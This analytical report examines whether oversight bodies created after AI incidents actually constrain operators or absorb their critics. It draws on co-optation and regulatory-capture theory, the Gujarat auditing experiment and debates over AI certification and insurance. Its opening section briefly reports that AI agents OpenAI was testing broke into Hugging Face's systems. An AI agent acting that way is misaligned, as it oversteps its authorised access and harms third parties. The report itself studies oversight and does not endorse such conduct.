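# Oversight bodies created after AI incidents: do they constrain operators or absorb their critics?

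## Kinds of oversight body and the powers they can have

When an AI system causes harm or a scandal, the company or agency responsible often announces an oversight body, such as a council of outside experts, a committee of directors or an investigation. Governments also set up their own. The members tend to be well known, and sometimes they include people who had publicly objected to the system. Some of these bodies change how the company works, while others meet a few times and change nothing, and the former objectors talk to reporters less than they used to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models,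 employed two of the three.

In this report, an oversight body matters if it constrains the operator, meaning the company or public agency that builds or runs the AI system. A body constrains the operator when it causes a change in conduct that would not have happened otherwise. The worry is that it will instead lead to co-optation, in which an organisation brings its critics inside and their opposition weakens.

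An official definition of "AI incident" appears in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It covers an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". Some oversight bodies are created after controversies that don't meet the definition of an incident because nobody has yet been harmed, and this report covers those bodies too.

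### Five kinds of body

An advisory council is a group of outsiders whom an operator consults. The operator creates the council, can ignore its advice and can close it. A council can normally ask questions and give opinions, and its members can resign in public. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives two examples that ended badly. Google shut its council a week after announcing it. The other example is the policing-technology board of Axon, the maker of the Taser, which had two official meetings a year.

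Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, fits the category only loosely. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Meta has agreed in advance to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but the board can only make recommendations on wider policy.

A board committee consists of a company's own directors and has whatever powers the full board gives it, which can be extensive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, has the final say on whether the company releases a new model, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). Some companies also run committees of ordinary staff. Schuett and colleagues point out that these get information easily, but senior management can disband them, and their members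 have little protection if they recommend something unwelcome.

An invited investigator is an outside group that examines an incident with the operator's consent and on agreed terms. Outsiders seldom see those terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe assessments done under one-off confidential contracts, which let developers substantially influence their timing, scope and publication. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A government body can also depend on the operator's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), it does so at the discretion of the companies, which can withdraw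 their cooperation at any time.

A statutory investigator is a public body with legal powers to investigate and compel evidence. Familiar examples from aviation are the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States and the BEA in France. A legislature creates such a body before an accident happens, so nobody has to negotiate access afterwards. The body usually produces findings about causes and recommendations that it relies on others to carry out. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that the separation of airlines, regulators and investigators is essential to aviation's system, because without it operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

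A regulator is also created by law, but its job is to enforce rules. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses the bank supervisor as its model. The supervisor first asks questions, then issues a warning, then an order, and in the most serious cases can freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital. Under EU law, the authorities that supervise AI systems can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises unannounced and in some circumstances read source code (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Because a regulator deals with the same firms for years, it risks capture, which means gradually coming to favour their interests over the public's.

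An oversight body's official title is a poor guide to its powers. The EU's AI Act, for instance, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. *The Law of Stop* (2026) interprets the Act as allowing the panel to raise concerns about a model but giving it no independent power to compel access or require action on its findings.

### Eight questions

Two oversight bodies of the same kind can have very different charters, so it helps to ask about specific powers. The first six questions below are about the body's powers, and a reader can answer them on the day the body is announced if the operator publishes the terms. The last two are about outcomes and take longer to answer.

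1. Appointment: who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
2. Money: who pays, and can the payer stop?
3. Evidence: what can the body get without the operator's consent?
4. Publication: can it publish without the operator's approval?
5. Veto: can it stop or delay anything?
6. Duty to reply: must the operator answer its findings?
7. Change: what did the operator do differently?
8. Critics: did critics who joined go on criticising in public?

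Most of the questions about powers are old. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), a statement by the world's national audit offices, calls for security of tenure, financial autonomy, unrestricted access to information, freedom to decide the content and timing of reports, and effective follow-up on recommendations. These demands cover all of the first six questions except the one about a veto. State auditors have long worked without the power to halt what they audit, so a body without a veto can still be useful.

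Appointment and funding both affect a body's independence, which Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce to who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. Schuett and colleagues would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for the substance of their decisions. Brundage and colleagues observe that it is not enough to bar fees that depend on results, because an auditor may still suspect that the next contract depends on a favourable report. Meta addressed this by paying several years of the Oversight Board's funding into the trust in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a pooled fund to which all the laboratories contribute.

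The evidence a body can obtain determines what it can conclude. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) examines one imagined incident at three levels of access to the system and reaches different conclusions depending on the access. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators of AI agents need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent could use. An operator holds nearly all of this, and it can refuse a request, delay an answer or bury the important page in a long document.

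An oversight body may also get less access than it was promised. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced a programme that placed staff from four outside organisations there as "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.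 It may do so, but under the announced terms the assessors need the company's consent for most access.

What an oversight body can publish depends on small clauses in its contract. Many contracts give the operator the right to remove material from a report before publication. METR states in its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This kind of disclosure makes it easier for readers to judge how much the operator's right to redact affected the report.

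A veto is harder to judge when outsiders cannot see how it is used. An article in Just Security complains that OpenAI's committee does not make its decisions public, and that having the committee did not stop the company from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because the committee may have approved the features for good reasons or never considered them, and outsiders cannot tell which. An oversight body also needs staff and access to use its formal powers. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) suspects that the OpenAI nonprofit, which is supposed to oversee the company, lacks both, but concedes that much of the relevant information is not public.

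Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that no one has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They cite the Swiss banking regulator FINMA as a warning. FINMA had broad powers, used many of them and worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. This is the reason for the seventh question. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count the decisions that changed after a challenge, which is a better measure than the number of stops because frequent stops can come from a vigilant supervisor or a badly run company.

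The eighth question is about the people who join the body. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined its nonprofit board and the safety committee in September 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He made this criticism publicly as he joined, so what he says after a year or two on the committee will be better evidence of whether it absorbs its critics.

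### An invented council

Suppose a company's chatbot gives several people dangerous advice about medicines, and newspapers report it. Three weeks later the company announces a Council on Responsible AI. A former health minister chairs it, and its nine members include a doctor who had attacked the chatbot in print. The council's terms below are invented but plausible.

| Question | In the press release | In the charter |
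|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Nine eminent, independent members | The chief executive appoints members for one year and may decline to renew |
| Money | A dedicated budget | The company's policy department sets the sum each year |
| Evidence | Access to relevant internal information | The legal department decides what is relevant |
| Publication | A public annual report | The company may remove anything it considers confidential |
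| Veto | Review of every major launch | The launch does not wait for the review |
| Duty to reply | Quarterly meetings with the chief executive | No obligation to answer in writing |

The council scores zero on the six questions about power. After a year, the chatbot attaches a warning to any answer about doses, which looks like a slight improvement, but the product team had drafted that warning before the council first met. The doctor has written nothing about the chatbot since joining the council, possibly because of a confidentiality clause, a change of mind or a busy year.

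Such a council can still have some influence. The company may listen to senior members where it would ignore junior ones, and Schuett and colleagues think seniority matters most on boards that can only advise. A threat to resign also has some force. But everything the council achieves depends on the company's goodwill, which is likely to be scarcest when the advice is expensive to follow.

Fixing this would not require a statute either. The company could give members fixed terms, put the budget in a trust it cannot withdraw from, let the council publish over its objections, and bind itself to answer each recommendation publicly. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends roughly the same measures: irrevocable funding, staggered terms with removal only for cause, published reasons, and a public response from the company even to non-binding advice.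 Yoshino and Lemos both sit on Meta's Oversight Board and are in effect recommending their own design, but their list closely matches what the state auditors wanted in 2007.

### Three traps in judging real cases

Failures get more press than quiet successes. News outlets covered the collapse of Google's council and the resignation of nine of Axon's eleven board members. Far fewer people have heard of the internal review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which according to Schuett and colleagues played a key role in how the company released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Brundage and colleagues likewise report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release, and no scandal followed for the press to cover. Even systematic collections can share this skew, since the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor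 takes its cases from news outlets. We can only guess how large the skew is. Reports of quiet successes are also hard to rely on because they often come from the company itself, and the account of DeepMind's committee rests on DeepMind's own blog post.

A change that follows advice was not necessarily caused by it. Yoshino and Lemos write that the Oversight Board has made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta has adopted, "by the Board's count", roughly 75 percent of them in whole or in part. This shows that Meta responds to the board, but not how many of the changes it had already planned, how much "in part" covers, or whether the board learned to recommend what Meta would accept. Better evidence would be a dated record of what the company intended before it received the advice, or a change that it had resisted and that cost it money. Counting adopted recommendations can also miss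 influence that comes before any recommendation is written, since Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an outside review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier.

Many councils recruit experts who were never critics. Schuett and colleagues advise companies to consider a candidate's expertise, diversity, seniority and public perception, and note that a celebrity adds "glamor" which the company can use for publicity. They do not list a record of opposing the company. If a computer science professor had no public quarrel with a company before joining its council, their silence afterwards is not evidence of co-optation. Answering the eighth question properly requires knowing what each member was saying before being invited.

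## Theories of why critics are brought in and overseers are captured

Sociologists studied what happens to critics inside an organisation long before AI councils existed. The founding study, Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), examines the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an agency the US government created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. The agency had powerful enemies, and it advertised a policy of working through local people and institutions. Selznick wanted to know what it gave up in return for their support.

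Selznick described co-optation as a defence in which an organisation under threat absorbs outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to survive. What the outsiders receive depends on the threat. If the organisation lacks legitimacy with the general public, it can give them visible positions but keep control of decisions, which Selznick called formal co-optation. The TVA did this with county farmers' associations that helped run its fertiliser demonstrations. The farmers held meetings and did much of the work, while officials continued to set policy.

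A few outsiders may instead be strong enough to wreck the organisation, and titles will not satisfy them. The organisation then gives them real power, usually without announcing it, which is called informal co-optation. The TVA handed its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby for better-off farmers. Under the colleges' influence, the agency gave up its policy of keeping a wide strip of public land around its reservoirs. It also took the colleges' side against other federal agencies, including one that served poor tenant farmers.

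Informal co-optation therefore changed the TVA's policy, although it was much less visible to the public than the farmers' associations were. Similarly, a large customer with no official role at an AI company might have more say over a release date than nine eminent council members. Such a customer would constrain the operator, but in its own interest, which may differ from the public's, just as the agricultural colleges did not speak for tenant farmers.

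Later scholars have mostly kept the more critical part of Selznick's idea. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) presents co-optation as a pernicious method by which leaders invite others to share power while preserving their own. That describes the farmers' associations better than the colleges. *Power Plays*, a reanalysis of the TVA's early years, puts more weight than Selznick did on New Deal conflicts and "ruthless domination". Selznick's distinction is useful for sorting cases, but a study of one agency cannot show how often each kind of co-optation occurs.

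### Four outcomes for protest groups

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) examines 53 American groups that challenged an opponent between 1800 and 1945. It records whether the opponent came to accept each group as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests, and whether the people the group spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or soon after. Combining the two answers gives four possible outcomes.

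| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption | Collapse |

Co-optation here means that critics are included but gain nothing else. In preemption, critics constrain a company without being included, as when it withdraws a feature after a campaign but never speaks to the campaigners.

According to Fuller's review of research on nonviolent action, 49 percent of the groups won most or all of the advantages they sought, about one in ten were co-opted, and roughly four in ten collapsed. Most groups that gained acceptance also gained something for their members, which counts against the view that accepting a seat usually leads to co-optation. But strong groups may have won both the seat and the advantages because of their strength. The sample also contains many trade unions, which can strike, unlike a professor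 on an advisory council.

*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) reviews two decades of argument over Gamson's data. Critics objected that one group's success could depend on another's, that the measures were crude, and that Gamson's simple tables could not separate one cause from another. Several reanalyses with better statistics still supported the main finding, that a group's own goals and organisation matter. One of them, by Frey and colleagues in 1992, found that groups did better if they avoided internal factions and did not seek to displace their opponent. An invitation to join a council could create such a faction, with moderates on the council and the rest of the group suspicious of them.

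In the most damaging reanalysis, Jack Goldstone (1980) found that success depended on broad national crises and that organisation and tactics had no effect. If a similar pattern holds for AI, a scandal may produce both the council and the concession, and the council will get credit for a change the scandal caused.

### How overseers come to favour the industry

Capture is a worry about overseers who start with considerable power, unlike the critics at risk of co-optation, who start with little. The classic prediction of capture dates from 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railroads. Olney wrote that the regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, satisfied the public's demand for supervision even though that supervision was almost entirely nominal. He also predicted that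 the Commission would take the railroads' view more readily as it aged, and so become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

Olney's letter influenced the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) gave regulatory agencies a life cycle with four stages:

1. Gestation: a crisis or scandal builds demand for action, and after a long struggle the legislature creates an agency.
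2. Youth: the agency is zealous but inexperienced, and faces well-organised firms that know the business better.
3. Maturity: the public and the politicians turn to other things. The agency needs support from somewhere, and the firms are the only people still paying attention, so it learns to get along with them.
4. Old age: the agency protects the existing order and its own routines until another scandal starts the cycle again.

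In this account, capture doesn't require bribery, because the industry stays attentive after public attention fades. If Bernstein was right, an oversight body's first year will give too favorable an impression of it. However, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, caution that Olney's letter shows only what one interested observer expected, and does not prove that the Commission adopted the railroads' view.

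The economist George Stigler explained the same drift by incentives. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The reasoning starts from a rule that moves money from many people to a few firms. Each of the many loses too little to spend time finding out about it. Each firm gains enough to hire lobbyists and support friendly politicians, so officials hear mostly from one side. The Texas Politics Project's *Three Theories Public Interest* gives the example of electricity prices, where a few dollars a month for a household can mean millions for the utility. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called the result "client politics", in a definition quoted in Knowledge Problem's *What is Regulatory Capture?*

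Stigler's examples were rules that established businesses wanted, such as occupational licences that keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss think that corrosive capture, in which firms press for weaker rules or enforcement, is now more common. Corrosive capture is the more likely danger for a body meant to slow down an AI release, although a large developer might also welcome safety rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow.

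An AI incident temporarily changes the balance of interests in Stigler's theory of regulation. A family that has lost someone has as much at stake as any company, and reporters will publicize its complaint for free. Once the coverage stops, the company again faces users who each have much less at stake than it does.

Capture can also come about through information. A regulator that must rely on existing companies to deliver a service may come to identify the public's interest with theirs, according to a passage in a collection of writings on capture by the Technology Liberation Front (2010), a technology policy blog. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of very complex industries need specialised knowledge that only the firms have, and that the firms can exploit that need. McCarty adds that the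 outcome may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Dependence on a company's information is therefore a reason to check an overseer's conclusions, but does not by itself show that they are corrupt.

OpenAI's internal arrangements in 2024 illustrate the problem. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, traced how a warning about a dangerous model would reach the company's directors. A technical team reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend that leadership take no action. Leadership, which Caputo took to mean the chief executive, appointed that group after consulting the board. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it relied on people the chief executive had chosen for its information. Caputo proposed secure tenure, independent funding and having the board ratify appointments.

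Cultural capture is slower. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term for regulators who absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary until they sincerely believe that advancing its agenda serves the public. Frequent contact and job moves between agencies and industry encourage this. Mark Green and Ralph Nader complained in 1973 that such moves blur "what should be a sharp line" between regulator and regulated. Expert advisers are open to the same influence, and Luigi Zingales has examined whether business interests have captured academic economists. An AI council drawn from researchers whose students, grants and computing power come from AI companies could share the companies' outlook from the start.

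Kwak's remedies include appointing an official devil's advocate and consulting experts from varied backgrounds. Neither would help much when an official wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation from the industry, which is another mechanism of capture that Carpenter and Moss describe.

### What counts as proof

All these mechanisms are plausible, which makes capture easy to allege. Stigler encouraged such allegations by arguing that one should deduce a policy's true purpose from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll warned that nearly every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some and can call them the captors.

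Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They ask anyone alleging it to do three things:

- State what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn.
- Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
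- Show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A motive alone does not meet the third demand. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could enter the American market, does not meet it, though Carpenter and Moss consider it the nearest thing to a proven case. Other famous cases look weaker on inspection. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence of improper pressure behind the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum, which scholars had for years blamed on established broadcasters. They also found that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) lists such a coincidence of interests among the explanations that researchers too rarely rule out.

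Companies seldom write down an intention to mislead the public, so the standard may miss some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss accept. It fits cultural capture least well. An overseer may come to think like a company without anyone at the company having planned it. By their definition that is not capture, though the public would be no better off than if it had been planned. For critics on AI councils, it would be sensible to establish separately whether a critic's opposition weakened after joining and whether the operator meant it to. Dated public statements can establish the first, but the second needs internal documents or testimony.

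Capture also comes in degrees, and Moss and Carpenter give a simple way to express this. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs and *C* the loss due to capture. If a policy is worth having only when its net benefit reaches some threshold *η*, capture is strong when

*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*

and weak when the policy still clears the threshold. Suppose the benefits are 10, the costs 4 and the threshold zero. A loss of 3 leaves a net benefit of 3, so the capture is weak, and abolishing the regulation would make things worse. A loss of 7 makes it strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

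*C* is hard to measure. In the online publication ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statute's intent as the benchmark, so that capture is a departure from what the legislature asked for. A voluntary AI council has no statute. Its charter is the nearest substitute, but the operator wrote it, and a council that fully followed a weak charter would not count as captured.

### Should a critic join? A worked example

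In the invented case above, a doctor criticised a company's medical chatbot. The doctor and some allies want the company to stop the chatbot from recommending doses, and the company offers them seats on its council. The numbers in this example are also invented.

While the critics campaign from outside, they have a probability of 0.30 of changing the company's decision. If they join, they write fewer articles and reporters lose their best source, so the probability that outside pressure works falls to 0.15. Their advice inside works with probability 0.10. Assuming that the two routes are independent, the decision survives only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. The probability of change is therefore

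1 − 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.235.

Joining has lowered it from 0.30 to 0.235, even though the company sometimes takes the advice and the critics can truthfully say the company listens to them.

To find the break-even point, let *p* be the original outside probability, *r* the outside probability after joining and *q* the probability that inside advice works. Joining helps when

*q* > (*p* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

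Here that is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18, so inside advice would have to be nearly twice as effective as assumed. The answer depends heavily on how much outside pressure remains.

| Outside probability after joining | Inside probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 |

If only the doctor joins and the allies keep campaigning, the first row may be closer to the truth, and inside advice then needs to work only one time in ten. So a movement can reasonably send some of its members inside if the others keep campaigning.

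The total stays below 0.30 even if inside advice and outside pressure are not independent. The company might, for example, heed its council only when the newspapers are also angry. At one extreme, inside advice works only where outside pressure would have worked anyway, and the total is 0.15. At the other, the two never work in the same case, and the total is 0.25.

A more serious weakness is the comparison with 0.30, because scandals fade whether or not critics join councils. If outside pressure would soon have fallen to 0.20 anyway, 0.235 is an improvement. The doctor should compare joining with the campaign as it will be in a year, and people in the middle of a successful campaign tend to overestimate how strong it will be by then. The model also leaves out what the doctor would learn on the council, and it counts every change equally, even though a council might win many small changes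 and a campaign one large one.

### The case for joining

The knowledge a critic gains inside can be worth more than the advice they give. An outsider sees the chatbot's answers, while a council member may see the company's own tests and how often it overruled its safety staff. These facts improve both the critic's advice and their later criticism. Suppose the doctor stays for one decision, then leaves and campaigns on the next, with a 0.45 probability of changing it instead of 0.30. The expected number of changes over the two decisions is 0.235 + 0.45 = 0.685, compared with 0.60 for staying out. This works only if the doctor may use the knowledge after leaving, so a confidentiality clause can remove the best reason for joining and give the doctor a reason to stay out.

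Members can also object earlier than outsiders, who usually learn of a product when it goes on sale, after the company has spent money on it and promised it to customers. A member who hears about it at the design stage can object while it is still easy to change.

Members can also threaten to resign, as some members of AI boards have done. The threat is strongest when the company has used the member's name to reassure the public, because resigning takes that reassurance away. But a member can resign only once, so there is always a reason to wait for a more important decision. The threat loses its force when the company notices that the member keeps waiting.

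Critics can take part without being co-opted. Scholars of Indigenous politics have contrasted Australia, where participation in state institutions led to the Indigenous movement's co-optation, with Ecuador, where the movement avoided it. They count participation as productive if it brings concessions without unduly weakening the movement, and as counterproductive if the movement trades its influence for small gains. This is the same comparison as in the worked example, but with historical cases instead of probabilities. However, national movements have members and a political base of their own, while an academic who joins an AI council alone may have neither.

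### Ethics washing

The charge of "ethics washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", combines these worries and applies them to technology companies. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), the researcher Ben Wagner argued that talk of ethics was becoming an easy alternative to government regulation. The charge makes two claims that people often conflate. The first is that a company's principles and councils are for show, and the second is that the show persuades legislators to leave the company alone. Olney recommended using the railroad commission in this second way in 1892.

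Caputo gives some evidence for the second part. AI companies argued for self-regulation in response to SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly on the basis of such arguments. This shows that the promise of self-regulation influenced the veto, but not that any particular council did or that Newsom would otherwise have signed the bill.

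The philosopher and lawyer Elettra Bietti replied to the charge in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). Bietti accepted that companies misuse ethics, but objected to critics who dismiss ethical argument altogether, since people need it to say what is wrong with a product or a law. This argument is a better defence of ethics as a subject than of a council that cannot publish its conclusions.

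Caputo defends internal oversight on more practical grounds. Some AI laboratories adopted unusual governance structures before they had products to sell, which Caputo takes as a sign of real seriousness, and stronger safety teams could be built on the existing ones. Caputo also calls for outside regulation. On this view, the problems are weak terms and treating internal oversight as a substitute for law, and both can be fixed.

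Whether a council constrains a company also depends less on the company's motives than the charge of co-optation implies. A council founded for publicity can still embarrass the company if it has secure funding and the right to publish, while a sincere chief executive can create a useless one by leaving those protections out.

A council's value depends on what would have existed without it, which is hard to know. Carpenter and Moss compare weak capture with no regulation at all, and by that test even a feeble council may do a little good. But if the council helped to stop a law, it should be compared with that law, and a council that improves a few warnings could then be a large net loss. If no legislature was going to act, the council displaced nothing. California's legislature had already passed SB 1047 when Newsom vetoed it, so the alternative there was unusually concrete.

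## Experiments on auditors, inquiries and the effect of being heard

Nobody can know for certain what would have happened without a particular AI council. Experiments address this problem by assigning a reform at random and using those who don't receive it as a comparison. Researchers have run such experiments on factories in India, British citizens reading about a government failure, and students doing small tasks. None involved an AI company, but they test separate parts of the worry about co-optation.

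### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

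With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They placed about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
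- In the second year, the fund paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise rechecks at plants under the old system. Comparing auditors' readings with rechecks at the same plants gives a measure of false reporting. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's estimates across all pollutants.

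| | Within the legal limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old one, auditors had favoured numbers that would not attract attention. For airborne particles, they reported 73 percent of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but rechecks found only 19 percent in that range. This continued under the new system, but less often.

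Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants it had been assigned than at the plants that had hired it. The difference therefore cannot be explained only by the new system attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average is sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

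Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. Honest reports therefore mattered most to the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished. Honest auditing might have changed very little if the regulator had never punished anyone.

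The trial tested the reforms as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There were too few plants to test each reform separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some reforms to fail on their own. An auditor whose work nobody rechecks can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Rechecks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win next year's contract. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution jumped at the assigned plants just when the bonus began, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

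Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to see problems that develop slowly, such as collusion between auditors and the people doing the rechecks.

### Who should choose an AI company's auditor?

An August article in Fortune (2026) criticizes AI companies for deciding for themselves what counts as passing a safety test, whereas Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem could fly. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) adds that internal safety teams are fragile, since Meta and Microsoft have both closed AI ethics teams, and recommends independent certification. But a certifier hired by the developer can be in the same position as the Gujarat auditors under the old system.

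Ball (2025), a policy researcher, proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The case for private certifiers is that they understand the technology better than legislators and can update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law.

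The law professor Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that in most such proposals, including bills to license private auditors, the developer would pick and pay the certifier. A certifier that wants repeat business then has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for a lenient one. Competition therefore lowers standards, although it was supposed to raise them. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for fees from the companies whose securities they rated. Legal protection makes the problem worse, because the developer only has to do what earns the certificate.

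Supporters answer that the government could take away a lenient certifier's licence. Weil replies that to spot leniency, the government would need the expertise it was trying to borrow. Evidence from Gujarat supports part of each argument. Auditors there kept misreporting even though the regulator could strike them off for dishonesty. But the reform did not require the regulator to become an expert in measuring pollution, because engineering colleges did the rechecking.

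Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, a widely trusted American certifier that manufacturers pay to test their products. According to Weil, it earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay it now, but it still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones a faulty one would burn, so they look for the certifier's mark. An AI system can harm people who never bought or used it, and their preferences have little effect on sales.

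Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers assess the risk. An insurer has more reason than a certifier to avoid underestimating that risk. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and the true chance of a full payout is 2 percent a year. If the insurer puts the chance at 1 percent and sets its premium on that basis, it loses an average of $10 million a year, whereas a certifier that makes the same mistake still collects its fee.

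In the same example, if a disaster caused $1 trillion of damage, the insurer would still pay only $1 billion, so 99.9 percent of the loss would have no effect on the price of insurance. Weil accepts this limit and calls for public oversight of the most extreme risks and for requiring insurers to disclose their assessments. Sceptics also doubt that anyone can price a risk with no history. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches before there were records of losses, and that they can charge more when a system is hard to evaluate.

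Insurance has two other problems that get less attention. An insurer pays only when someone traces a harm to the developer and wins a claim, so harms that are slow to appear or hard to trace would cost it little. Insurers also compete for developers' business, and one that expects to leave the market before the claims arrive may be as lenient as any auditor.

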